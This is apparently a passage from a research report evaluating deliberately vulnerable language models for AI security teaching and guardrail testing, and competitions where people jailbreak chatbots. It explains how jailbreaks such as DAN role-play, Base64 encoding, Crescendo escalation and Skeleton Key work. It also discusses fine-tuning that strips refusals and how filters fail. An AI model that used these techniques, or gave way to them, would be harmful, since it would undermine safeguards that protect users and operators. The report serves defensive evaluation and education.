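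Nobody has published a test of whether Basileak complies with harmful requests outside the game. That depends partly on which model it was built from. TII describes Falcon 7B as a "raw, pretrained model" and recommends adding guardrails before any production use. As a base model, it does not consistently refuse harmful requests. If Basileak's makers started from this version, as the name suggests, rather than the separate instruction-following version, they had little or no safety training to remove and had to train the model to refuse before training it to give in.

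That training could have made the model more or less cautious with other requests. It may have learned to give its scripted refusal to anything suspicious, which would make it slightly more cautious than the original. Or it may have learned that a claim of authority justifies any request, including one for help with fraud. Someone could test this by giving the same harmful requests to Basileak and to both versions of Falcon 7B, first plainly and then with each of the twelve kinds of attack. An expert would also have to check the answers, since a model can comply and still be wrong.

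The likely harm is small in any case. TII trained Falcon 7B in about two weeks in March 2023, mostly on web pages, with technical writing making up only 2% of the text, so its knowledge is limited and old. Anyone who wants a Falcon model without safety training can already download the original, and Hugging Face recorded 371,627 downloads of it in a single month. The same method would be riskier with a newer model that knows more and was trained to refuse, because it could weaken the refusals that stop the model from sharing dangerous knowledge.

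OWASP tells people not to use Basileak in production, with real users or data, or to bypass the safety measures of production systems. These instructions are reasonable, but they work only if downloaders choose to follow them.

### Three refusals, then the secret

Basileak refuses up to three times with the same fixed wording and then complies. OWASP intends this to teach that scripted refusals are "no defense against persistence". The lesson is sound but limited. A developer who sees a chatbot refuse one request for a password may think the password is safe, but Basileak shows that a model can refuse a request and still comply when asked again.

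Persistence works differently on an ordinary model. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt, four attempts have about a 19% chance of at least one success, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59. On a commercial service, the operator might notice long before then. Basileak gives in by about the fourth request because its makers trained it to, and a student who has played only this game may expect other models to break just as quickly.

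Asking again in the same conversation is also different, because the earlier refusals become part of the text that the model continues, which may make another refusal more likely. Repetition can have the opposite effect on people. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) lists repetition as a persuasion strategy because a point that people hear several times, in different words, becomes familiar and starts to seem true. Basileak's fixed limit does not closely imitate either process.

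The limit on refusals can also mislead students about which techniques work. Suppose a player is refused after a claim of authority, an emergency and a request for a summary, then gets the flag with a fake debug command. The player will probably conclude that debug commands work best, though any fourth message might have worked. OWASP describes the flags as a reward for correct technique, but a model that gives in after a set number of refusals also rewards persistence. The project doesn't report how often players could win by repeating a plain request. A teacher can check by sending the same simple question four times in a new conversation.

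Students learning to defend systems could also wrongly conclude that the fix is to vary the scripted refusals or end the conversation after three attempts. Either might slow an attacker down, but the model would still have access to the password. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June. Until someone solves it, it is safer to follow David C's recommendation for real systems and assume that an attacker will eventually confuse the model. A developer who assumes this keeps the password out of the system prompt, so its security doesn't depend on how many times the model refuses.

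## Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B, a model that complies and then explains

Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B is a small model from October 2025. Its maker trained it to comply with an attack, then name the technique, explain why it worked and suggest defences. Players who beat a stage of Basileak get a flag and a hint, but have to work out for themselves why the attack succeeded.

The model card, *Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B*, credits an "AI Security Education Initiative" and gives no contact details. Ben Kereopa-Yorke owns Zen0, the Hugging Face account that hosts the model. A Sessionize speaker profile under that name describes a senior security researcher at Microsoft in Melbourne who also co-leads OWASP's list of machine-learning security risks. The card acknowledges published work by Microsoft and OWASP but doesn't present the model as a project of either.

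Kereopa-Yorke released the model as an adapter for Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about three billion parameters. The adapter is a 457-megabyte set of adjustments that a user loads on top of the original model. Training took about 12 hours on one gaming graphics card.

### The two-part response

In the model card's sample exchange, a user tells the model to play a character without restrictions and asks how to create malware. The first part of the response begins to answer. The second part opens with an alert that a jailbreak has occurred, then gives the type of attack, a difficulty rating out of ten, four reasons the attack worked, some defensive code, the relevant Australian rules and a few references.

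Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B puts the explanation right next to the student's own attempt, an advantage over a textbook. WebGoat explains a flaw before the student exploits it, so the student already knows what to look for. With this model, the student can try something, see the result and then read about it.

Two of the four reasons in the sample match David C's point that a language model doesn't reliably separate the owner's instructions from the user's text. But the model produces these reasons because similar text follows attacks in its training examples, not because it has examined itself. It would produce similar text whether or not the reasons were the real causes.

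The sample also includes statistics that a student might copy into an essay, such as a fall in the success rate of this kind of role-play from between 80% and 90% in 2023 to under 5% in 2025, and an estimated 16,200 AI-related security incidents in 2025. It lists general references, such as OWASP's entry on prompt injection, but cites none of them for either figure. A model this small may also reproduce numbers incorrectly, so a teacher should check them before a class relies on them.

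### From first jailbreak to incident response

The *AI Security & Jailbreak Defence Course* by Kereopa-Yorke (Benjamin-KY on GitHub) has 15 lessons built around the model. Each lesson is a notebook that mixes explanations with code the student can run. The listed durations total between 20 and 21 hours.

The first four notebooks teach attacks. Students carry out a first jailbreak, then try role-play, requests encoded in a format such as Base64, and "Crescendo", in which the attacker starts with harmless messages and gradually escalates. The fourth covers "Skeleton Key", an attack named by Microsoft in which the user persuades the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. The fifth covers the model's internal activity while it responds to attacks.

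Defence begins in the sixth notebook, where students build seven layers of protection, including checks on the model's input and output. Later notebooks cover automated attack testing, firmer system prompts and a dashboard that detects attacks as they happen. After a contest with 15 challenges, the course includes the rules for particular industries, further training to make a model more resistant, attacks hidden in images, and tampering with models before a company downloads them. In the last notebook, students respond to an incident by reconstructing what the attacker did and working out whether Australian law requires them to notify the privacy regulator.

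Eight of the 15 notebooks are mainly about defence, and they take up about 60% of the course time. Both figures depend on some judgement calls, since automated attack testing is used for both attack and defence, and some of the attack lessons also discuss prevention. The shorter versions of the course have a different balance.

| Version | Notebooks | Listed time | Share of time mainly on defence |
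|---|---|---|---|
| Full course | All 15 | 20 to 21 hours | About 60% |
| Fast track | 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 | About 6 hours | About 25% |
| Workshop | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | About 4 hours | 33% to 40% |

The fast track drops monitoring and incident response but keeps three attack lessons and the contest. A busy teacher is likely to choose one of the short versions, so the 60% figure may overstate how much defence most students would learn.

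The notebook on further training lists a drop in attack success rate from 45% to 4.8%. The course page doesn't identify the model, the judge or the number of prompts behind these figures. Even a carefully measured improvement might not carry over to other attacks. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that training small models against attacks made them more resistant to similar ones but helped much less against conversations that escalate gradually. A student who retrains a model on single-message attacks and tests it on similar ones could therefore overestimate how well it resists other attacks.

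### What the 15 tests show

The card reports a "100% compliance rate" and describes the model as ready for teaching. The rate comes from 15 tests, four of which were harmless questions that any working chatbot should answer. The other 11 were attacks: three role-plays, three encoded requests, three prompt injections and two uses of Skeleton Key.

Eleven successes in 11 attempts are encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 72% to 100%. A model that complied with only 72% of such attacks would still produce a perfect run about 3% of the time. The results for individual attack types are even less certain. Two successes in two attempts with Skeleton Key are compatible with a true rate as low as 16%. The card also advertises Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, but all 15 tests are single-turn and only 17 of the training examples have more than one turn. A teacher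 planning the third notebook would have to test Crescendo first.

The harmless questions also affect the other scores. The card reports that the model identified the type of attack in 13 of 15 tests (86.7%), though only 11 tests contained an attack. At least two of the four harmless questions must therefore have counted as correct, presumably because the model rightly named no attack. If all four did, the model identified nine of the 11 real attacks, or 82%.

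The headline "overall quality score" of 96.7% equals the average of only two of the five rows in the results, compliance (100%) and educational feedback (93.3%). The average of all five is lower, at 85.3%, because the model mentioned the Australian context in only eight tests. Both averages meet the card's target of more than 85%, but the second does so by only 0.3 percentage points.

The card also has a smaller discrepancy in its count of training examples. It states a total of 1,214, which matches its list of sources, but its list of categories adds up to 1,184. The missing 30 may be examples of Skeleton Key, which the card lists as an attack it covers but not as a category of data. The discrepancy doesn't affect how the model works, but it suggests that nobody checked the card closely before publication, which is a reason to rerun the tests instead of relying on the reported scores.

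### A lock that may never have been fitted

The starting model matters because getting past refusals is an achievement only if the model refuses. According to the card, Kereopa-Yorke started from Qwen2.5-3B, "BASE variant, not Instruct", which Alibaba had not yet turned into an assistant. The course page names Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained to follow instructions. The two are easy to confuse because Alibaba built the Instruct version from the base model, as a copy of its model card in iseddik's *qwen3B_attack* shows. The course page also lists "and variants", so some notebooks may use the Instruct version as an ordinary model for comparison. The card is better evidence of what the adapter was made for, because its loading code attaches the adapter to the base model.

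Kereopa-Yorke's own training probably didn't teach the model to refuse either. The card lists attacks, which the model learned to comply with and explain, and 530 ordinary questions, which it learned to answer normally. No category pairs a plainly worded harmful request with a refusal. Basileak may also have started from a base model, but its makers trained it to refuse in the first stage.

Suppose a student tries a well-known role-play in the first notebook and gets a harmful answer followed by the alert. If the model would have answered the same question without the role-play, the alert's explanation is false, because inventing a character didn't get around any guidelines. In that case, the model answered because nobody had trained it to refuse. The lesson on the model's internal activity would have the same problem, since students would be looking for the mechanism of a jailbreak in a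 model with no safeguards to bypass.

This is likely but not certain, because some base models refuse requests. In an example from *MLLMEraser* (2025), the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a related model that also accepts images, refused to write a misleading review of a product the writer had never used. A base model can pick up refusals from chatbot conversations in its training text. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and training on hundreds of compliant answers could have removed any tendency to refuse that Qwen2.5-3B had.

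Starting from the Instruct version wouldn't have guaranteed working safeguards. Wang and colleagues asked 59 small instruction-trained models 70 undisguised harmful questions, and 22 of the models answered more than half. Larger models can be just as compliant. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests.

The tests on Kereopa-Yorke's model card include no plain harmful requests, and a control that used them would settle the question. This control would be easy to run because Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B is an adapter. A tester can load Qwen2.5-3B with and without it, then load the Instruct version, and give all three the same harmful requests, both plain and disguised. The tester should also include harmless questions, to catch a model that refuses everything or labels harmless questions as attacks.

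If the weakened model refused most of the plain requests but answered the disguised ones, students would be getting past real refusals, though the model would have been trained to give way to those disguises. Results from the Instruct version would show whether the attacks also work on a model that nobody had weakened.

Kereopa-Yorke could rebuild the model from the Instruct version, but the ordinary questions in the training data would then need a control too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with between 34% and 59% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning on each of three general-purpose sets of instructions and coding tasks, but with 0.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. A rebuilt model might therefore lose its refusals because of the 530 ordinary questions,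 and training a version on those questions alone would test this. More than one such version would be needed, because three training runs on a single general-purpose set ended at 34%, 47% and 59% compliance.

A better starting point would be to add plain harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data, then confirm that the finished model still refuses them, so that students could see it do so. Learners already follow this order in Zscaler's *Fundamentals of AI Security (EDU-111) Self-Guided Lab*. They ask a model for something unsafe, such as a phishing message, and may see it refuse, then reframe the request as role-play or training and see it comply. Kereopa-Yorke's second notebook covers how to measure attack success rates, so a teacher could add the plain request there without changing the rest of the course.

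### The harmful answer comes first

The card presents the explanation as a mitigation for the model's tendency to produce dangerous information. The explanation can't prevent misuse, because it comes after the user has the answer.

The explanation may not appear even when a student wants it. The card's sample code limits each response to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, which must cover the harmful answer, the defensive code and the notes on Australian law. A long answer would leave no room for the explanation. The card also says that the model "always" provides feedback, but one of its 15 test responses contained none.

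It is unclear how much harm the model's answers could do. The card warns that the model will comply with harmful requests, but also states that the training data contains no actual malware or exploits. In the sample exchange, the answer about malware trails off after a few words. "Compliance" could mean usable instructions or only a willing first sentence, and the card doesn't explain how the tester judged it. Small models also tend to contain less knowledge that could be misused. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that in FAR.AI's tests of Llama 3 models, dangerous capabilities without safeguards grew with model size. And if the base model rarely refused harmful requests, the adapter gives a misuser little that Alibaba's original download didn't.

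A developer could avoid the harmful answer by training the model to explain an attack without complying. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar approach, which turns harmful web pages into conversations where a user makes a harmful request and the assistant briefly explains why it is inappropriate. These explanations focus on the harm because the goal was to make a model safer. A model for a security course would instead have to identify the manipulation and explain why it works on other models.

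A model that only explained the attack would avoid giving the harmful answer, but it would be closer to a searchable textbook than to a practice target. Much of the value of a practice target is that students can see the attack succeed. A student whose role-play prompt gets only a polite explanation has no proof that role-play works on any model.

Students can see an attack succeed without getting a harmful answer if the prize is harmless. In OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader*, Brinnae Bent describes giving Duke University students a chatbot instructed not to award an A. The students try to talk it into awarding one. A developer could combine this with Kereopa-Yorke's explanations by training a model to refuse a plain request for a made-up password, reveal it under a particular attack, and then explain the attack. Cutting off the explanation would leave only a worthless password.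 The developer would still have to test whether the training had weakened other refusals, as with Basileak.

### No results from students

There appears to be no published evaluation of the model or the course with real students. The course page lists what students should be able to do after all 15 notebooks, including defending against more than 20 jailbreak techniques, but these are aims, and the page reports no test scores, completion rates or class feedback. Bent's assignment has had real students, but the interview describes what Bent hoped to teach and includes no measure of what they learned.

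It isn't clear that anyone has taught with the model, either. Hugging Face doesn't track its downloads. A March 2026 copy of Kereopa-Yorke's GitHub profile shows two stars for the course, which are roughly like bookmarks by other users. People can use a course without starring it, but two stars is low for a course with formats for universities and companies.

The course already has most of what an evaluation would need, including more than 30 quiz questions and a scored contest. A teacher could have one group practise on Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B and another on the ordinary Instruct version, and give both groups the quiz before and after the lessons. The quiz should include some transcripts of a model answering a harmful request after a role-play, each paired with its response to the same request asked plainly. Students who understand the subject should be able to identify the cases where the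 role-play made no difference.

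## DV-LLM, a weak model for testing filters

DV-LLM, short for "Damn Vulnerable LLM", is a weakened model for engineers who build guardrails. A Hugging Face user called Jake fine-tuned it from SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. Jake's model card, *dv-llm-3b-sft-v0*, describes DV-LLM as a language-model counterpart to Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA). Engineers attack the model, put their filter around it, repeat the attacks and report how far the attack success rate falls.

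DV-LLM is easier to judge than the two teaching models because a model for testing filters only has to fail often, consistently and in known ways. Jake calls this version a validation run and plans others with more training data.

### Why engineers want a fixed target

Suppose a company attacks a commercial chatbot in March and succeeds 20% of the time. It adds a filter, repeats the attacks in May and succeeds 10% of the time. The filter may have caused the drop, or the chatbot's developer may have changed the model in April.

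Developers often make such changes without telling users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek kept one model name in its programming interface for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine developers it examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

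Even an open-weight model may not be a constant test target if another company runs it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities each one gave to possible first tokens. These normally vary a little, so a sudden large shift suggests a change. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, but any of these could alter the result of a filter test. An engineer who wants a constant target therefore has to download the weights and run them privately, or find a host that identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found only one such host, Replicate.

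The settings have to stay the same too. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the starting model reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, and its standard template adds the date to the instructions. If DV-LLM kept that template, it would receive slightly different text when the same test was run on different days.

But the original SmolLM3 also stays unchanged on an engineer's own computer, so this argument supports downloading a model whether or not it has been weakened. The argument for weakening a model is that its own refusals can hide how much a filter contributes. Suppose a filter catches 60% of attacks, whether or not they would have worked. If the model refuses 95 attacks out of 100, the filter reduces the successes from five to about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the model gives in to 70, the filter reduces the successes to about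 28.

An engineer can test a filter that checks only users' messages without a target model, by giving the filter a set of attacks and counting how many it blocks. A weak model is more useful for testing filters that check responses, since those tests require harmful responses. Jake also suggests using DV-LLM as the compromised part of a larger system, to see whether the other parts contain the damage.

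### A small increase in weakness

Jake built DV-LLM with garak, a free NVIDIA program that scans language models for weaknesses. Garak sends a model large numbers of attack prompts and uses automatic judges, called detectors, to score the responses (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024). Jake took exchanges from scans of seven models, kept those that a detector had scored as successful attacks, and trained SmolLM3 to respond in the same way. Jake then ran garak on both the original SmolLM3 and DV-LLM, which provides a control that Basileak and Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B lack.

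The clearest change was in "do anything now" (DAN) attacks, long role-play prompts that tell a model to act as a character without rules. Their success rate rose from 54.4% to 66.2%. The rate for encoding attacks, such as requests in Base64, rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. The rate for prompt injections named after the researcher Riley Goodside fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, though only six training examples were of this kind. The overall success rate rose from 3.8% to 6.1%.

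General ability barely changed. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, went from 83.9% to 83.5%. Jake describes the score on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, as roughly unchanged but gives no figure. Jake also designed the model to do badly on three standard safety tests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and AdvBench) but reports no scores for them.

The deliberate weakening therefore added little vulnerability. More than half of the role-play attacks already worked on SmolLM3, and about a third still fail on DV-LLM. The card labels the starting model "base", but Hugging Face had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. During that fine-tuning, Hugging Face tracked mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, but safety is not on the list, which may explain why SmolLM3 was so easy to manipulate.

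Other ordinary models are about as weak. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, records that Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct failed 161 of 256 attempts, or 63%, in one of garak's role-play tests. Jake's figure covers the whole family of tests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, an engineer who needs a model that often fails role-play tests can probably find an ordinary one.

Even the 12-point rise is uncertain, because Jake doesn't report margins of error, which garak calculates by default, or the number of prompts in each category. With 50 independent attempts on each model, the margin on the difference would be about 19 points either way, so the rise could be due to chance. With 256 attempts on each, the margin would be about 8 points, and the rise would probably be real.

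The training and test prompts also came from the same program, and Jake doesn't mention keeping any prompts out of training for the test, so DV-LLM may have seen some of the test prompts many times. If so, the increase partly reflects memorised responses, and the model may be hardly weaker than SmolLM3 against a role-play it hasn't seen.

Some of garak's detectors for role-play attacks look only for a sign that the model has adopted the character, such as the character's name followed by a colon. Another role-play test counts any response without a refusal message as a success, according to garak's documentation. A response can therefore count as a successful attack under either check without containing anything harmful. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* also acknowledges that a search for fixed markers misses successful attacks that don't contain them, so harmful responses can go undetected.

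Because Jake kept only the responses that detectors had flagged, DV-LLM may have learned to produce the markers those detectors look for more than to comply with harmful requests. This would distort a test of an output filter. If DV-LLM announced its new character and then told a harmless joke, a good filter would let the response through, and garak would count that as a failure of the filter.

### How the overall rate hides the role-play result

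The overall success rate is 6.1%, although the rate for role-play is 66.2%. Jake explains that the overall rate gives every test equal weight and that there are about 15 times as many encoding tests as role-play tests. The success rate for encoding is 2.1%, so the average without the other categories is (66.2 + 15 × 2.1) / 16 = 6.1%. The same calculation for the starting model, (54.4 + 15 × 0.4) / 16, gives the reported 3.8%.

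There are many encoding tests because a program can generate them easily. garak takes a set of texts, encodes each one in more than a dozen formats, and asks the model in several ways to decode and repeat them. The number of tests reflects how many combinations are possible, not how often real attackers use encoding attacks or how much harm those attacks do.

The table shows how this affects two hypothetical filters. The first halves the success rate of role-play attacks and does nothing else. The second stops every encoding attack but no role-play attacks.

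| Target | Role-play success | Encoding success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, no filter | 54.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| DV-LLM, no filter | 66.2% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| DV-LLM, filter that halves role-play success | 33.1% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| DV-LLM, filter that stops all encoding attacks | 66.2% | 0% | 4.1% |

The filters have similar overall rates, but the first prevents half of the role-play attacks that would otherwise succeed, while two out of three role-play attacks still succeed with the second. An engineer needs separate results for each category of attack to choose sensibly between them.

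Weighting the two categories equally would raise DV-LLM's overall rate to 34%, and the first filter would then reduce it to 18%. Equal weighting makes the role-play result more visible but is no more correct, because the right weights depend on which attacks a system faces. Derczynski and colleagues note that grouping garak's results differently changes the top-level scores. garak now offers a single score on a five-point scale, but its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on that score instead of the full results "a security risk - without exceptions".

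A model can also have a low rate in one category because it lacks the ability the attack depends on. To fail an encoding test, a model has to decode the text correctly, which a small model often can't do. In a sample run in Microsoft's documentation for a similar test, GPT-4o, a much larger model, decoded and repeated the text in 90% of 21 attempts. DV-LLM's 2.1% probably reflects limited ability more than caution, so it is a poor target for testing a filter against encoded attacks.

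### Whether a filter tuned on DV-LLM would protect another model

Jake trained DV-LLM on only 161 pairs of attacks and responses, most of them role-plays. About 91% came from scans of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, and Jake warns that DV-LLM may have picked up their style. An engineer who adjusts an output filter until it catches DV-LLM's responses may end up with one that recognises Grok's phrasing. Jake also says that new kinds of attack "may or may not succeed", so if one fails on DV-LLM with a filter in place, the filter may not be the reason.

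Filters can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public tests but only 33.8% of new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some of the guardrails had seen the public prompts in training. Filters tested with DV-LLM could likewise have seen garak's prompts, which are also public.

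How well a filter works on a different model also depends on what the filter examines. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, tested several on Llama 3 and on Vicuna 13B, which has weaker safety training. Defences that read the target's internal activity did worse on Vicuna because they rely on the target's own training to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. GuardReasoner, a separate model that judges the text, did well on both. Testing on DV-LLM could therefore undervalue defences that read internal activity, even if they work well on models with stronger safety training.

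Testing on DV-LLM can also overstate a filter's value. Suppose a company's own model already refuses every DAN prompt but gives in when a user escalates gradually over several messages. A filter that blocks only DAN prompts would do very well on DV-LLM but add no protection to the company's system. The company needs to know how many of the attacks that get past its own model the filter stops, and it can measure this only by testing the filter with that model.

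No one appears to have published a test of a filter on DV-LLM. Hugging Face recorded 44 downloads of Jake's *dv-llm-3b-sft-v0* in a month, and the model's discussion page has no posts. Jake requires people to request access, which may have kept the numbers down. Jake also argues that the model gives attackers almost no additional help.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would run the same attacks on DV-LLM with and without the filter, then do the same on the model the company plans to use. garak can do this, since it works on complete applications as well as bare models. The attacks should include some that nobody used to adjust the filter, and a person should check a sample of the responses for harmful content. The tester should report the number of attempts in each category and use one version of garak throughout, because its developers expect updates to change scores, usually for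 the worse.

None of this would catch a filter that blocks too much, so the test also needs harmless prompts, some of which should resemble attacks. These could include a novelist's request for a scene with a rebellious robot, a programmer's question about Base64 or a student's question about how DAN prompts work.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If a service receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks, a filter that catches nine of the attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would stop about 100 harmless messages a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would stop about ten.

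Many filters give each message a score and block those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so two filters are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. In the project notes *Headline metrics, operating-point pinpoints, and statistical apparatus*, the developer Behring proposes reporting the share of attacks caught at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The lowest rate takes a lot of data to measure, because a tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a filter's rate is below 0.1%.

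## The ai_gon3_rogu3 contest and how far easy targets prepare people for harder ones

Basileak and Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B have no published results from learners, so evidence on whether practising on a weak target helps people attack a stronger one has to come from elsewhere. One of the best sources is ai_gon3_rogu3, a September 2025 contest in which the same people could attack ten easy targets and one harder one. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, organised it with Hack The Box, which offers hacking exercises and courses. Players who beat all the easy targets did far better on the harder one, but the contest can't show that the easy targets prepared them for it.

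### Eleven challenges in ten days

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the contest platform's logs, which recorded each time someone started a challenge or captured a flag. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active, meaning they solved at least one challenge. The paper calls participants teams, but according to the launch post, *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne* (Bozdemir and Bertollo), each team could have only one member.

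The organisers rated ten challenges easy and the last one medium. Each involved getting an AI system in an invented setting to break its own rules.

| What the player had to do | Active players who solved each challenge |
|---|---|
| Get past a chatbot's restrictions to reach hidden data | 213 (98%) and 169 (78%) |
| Make the AI misjudge a situation, such as a support ticket's priority | 182 (84%) and 175 (81%) |
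| Obtain content reserved for paying customers | 182 (84%) and 168 (77%) |
| Get a secret code from an AI gatekeeper | 182 (84%) and 153 (71%) |
| Get prohibited content past a filter | 139 (64%) and 133 (61%) |
| Reach private performance reviews despite access rules | 74 (34%) |

The introductory challenge's 98.2% success rate is inflated because it counts only players who solved at least one challenge, and this was the easiest. Among everyone who registered, the rate was 42.3%. Of those who registered, 287 solved nothing, and the paper doesn't report how many of them attempted a challenge.

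Active players usually succeeded quickly. The median time between starting a first challenge and solving one was about 19 minutes, and 158 of the 217 needed less than an hour. Bozdemir and colleagues report that players reliably got past filters by changing a request's format, for example by encoding it in Base64. This suggests that the filters matched familiar wording and failed to detect the same meaning in another form. The paper gives no success rates for particular techniques, so it is unclear which worked best.

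Filters still stopped some people, since the two filter challenges had the lowest success rates of the ten easy ones. The biggest obstacle was the last challenge, where the AI was supposed to show performance reviews only to people in certain roles. The intended attack took several steps. Some players found a way to skip one of the application's features, and the organisers, who scored only the outcome, accepted their solutions. A flag from this challenge therefore doesn't always show that a player can carry out the intended attack.

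Bozdemir and colleagues also conclude that misleading a model's judgement is easier (82.5% average success) than extracting data from it (74.6%). The evidence is thin. Only two challenges involved misleading the model's judgement, and the solve counts in the paper give an average of 72% for the nine data challenges, not the reported figure. Without the last challenge, the data average rises to 77%. The remaining gap of about five percentage points could easily reflect how the organisers designed the two judgement challenges.

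### Why the strong players did well on the last challenge

The paper groups players by total solves. Of the 124 with at least ten, 73 solved the last challenge. Only 72 players solved all 11, so one of those 73 must have missed an easy challenge. Excluding that player, 123 players solved all ten easy challenges, and 72 of them (58.5%) also solved the last. Of the 93 players with fewer than ten solves, one solved the last challenge.

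Some of this difference arises because everyone with at least ten solves started the last challenge, while only 46 of the other 93 did. Still, only one of those 46 solved it.

These results could have arisen even if the easy challenges taught nobody how to beat the hard last one. For example, the entrants could have been 123 experts, who could already solve every easy challenge and had a 59% chance of solving the last, and 94 beginners, who had a 50% chance on each easy challenge and a 2% chance on the last. A beginner would have about a one in 1,000 chance of solving all ten easy challenges, so nearly everyone who did would be an expert. Without anyone improving, about 74 people would solve the last challenge, and nearly all of them would have solved the other ten.

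Persistence could produce the same pattern, because someone willing to spend an evening on one difficult chatbot will probably do the same with the next. To separate these explanations from learning, the organisers would have needed to test players before the contest and compare them with similar people who went straight to the last challenge, but they did neither. The paper also doesn't report the order in which players solved the challenges, though the logs contain the times.

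Players also arrived with different amounts of training. The launch post invited both veterans and the curious, and recommended a Hack The Box course to newcomers. A comparison of players who had and hadn't taken the course would have been interesting, though any difference might have arisen because keener people take courses. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 and z4nn, 2025), a summary on Hack The Box's blog, suggests that training could help close the skills gap. That may be true, but the contest didn't test it, and Hack The Box, which offers such training, has an interest in the answer.

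Even the flags are uncertain evidence of a person's skill, since a player can ask another AI model to write the attack. The rules in the launch post banned brute-force attacks and interference with other players but didn't mention AI help. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allowed AI help but required each team to record how it reached its answer, because the flag alone couldn't show whether the person or the model had done the work. A team got no points if its record jumped to a correct flag without explanation.

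The contest does support using easy targets at least to identify people who aren't ready for harder ones. Players who struggled with the easy challenges almost never solved the last one. Success on the easy challenges was a much weaker sign of readiness, since 51 of the 123 people who solved them all failed the last one. That challenge was only of medium difficulty, so the contest provides little evidence of how even its best players would do against a hardened frontier system.

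### Progress in public prompt games

Online games can provide better evidence because they record what players type as well as whether they win. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a password from a chatbot. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied about 15,400 people who played a special version in late 2024. The first level had no defences, and the second had only a short instruction that restricted what the chatbot could discuss or do. The next three came in random order. One added a filter for certain words, another added a second model to check the conversation, and another used a long, detailed instruction. The last level combined all three defences.

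Everyone who reached the last level had beaten each defence separately, yet most failed to beat them together. The main text gives success rates of 2.9% to 6.4%, depending on the chatbot's job. An appendix gives rates from 0% to 42% for different combinations of job and model, apparently because it counts a different group of players. The main text's rates may be too low, but even the highest rate in the appendix is below half.

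The successful players also had to keep trying. When GPT-4 acted as a general assistant, they sent an average of 4.7 prompts to beat the short instruction and 86.6 to beat the combined defences, so someone with the right ideas could still fail by giving up after 20 attempts.

Random order makes it easier to separate the effect of practice from differences in difficulty. *Reason to Play* (2026), a study of how people and AI models learn video games, explains that when levels come in a fixed order, a player who fails one and wins the next may have learned something, or the next level may be easier. With Gandalf's data, a researcher could compare people who faced the word filter first with people who faced it third, after practising on the other two defences.

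That comparison is flawed, though, because only people who had beaten two other defences reached the filter third, so many weaker players had already dropped out. The third-place group would probably do better even if practice had no effect. In the video-game study, players moved on if they hadn't won a level in the time allowed, which happened on 24.4% of levels. A prompt game could do the same, so that weak players reached the later levels too. Pfister and colleagues were comparing defences and didn't analyse learning, but they published their data for others to study.

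Another difficulty is that players copy one another. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), an online game in which people attack each other's accounts and defend their own, players can see every attack on their account. They tend to reuse the successful ones, which spread until most active players have a defence. A player who wins with a borrowed prompt may not know why it works. Whether it would also work on another model is a separate question about the models.

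People's attempts at ordinary prompting tend to improve. One test in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared people's first attempts at an image-generation task with their best attempts, and the best were significantly better. This is weak evidence of learning, because the best of several attempts will usually beat the first by luck alone. A fairer test would compare the first attempt at one task with the first attempt at a later, equally difficult one.

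### Studies of AI security teaching

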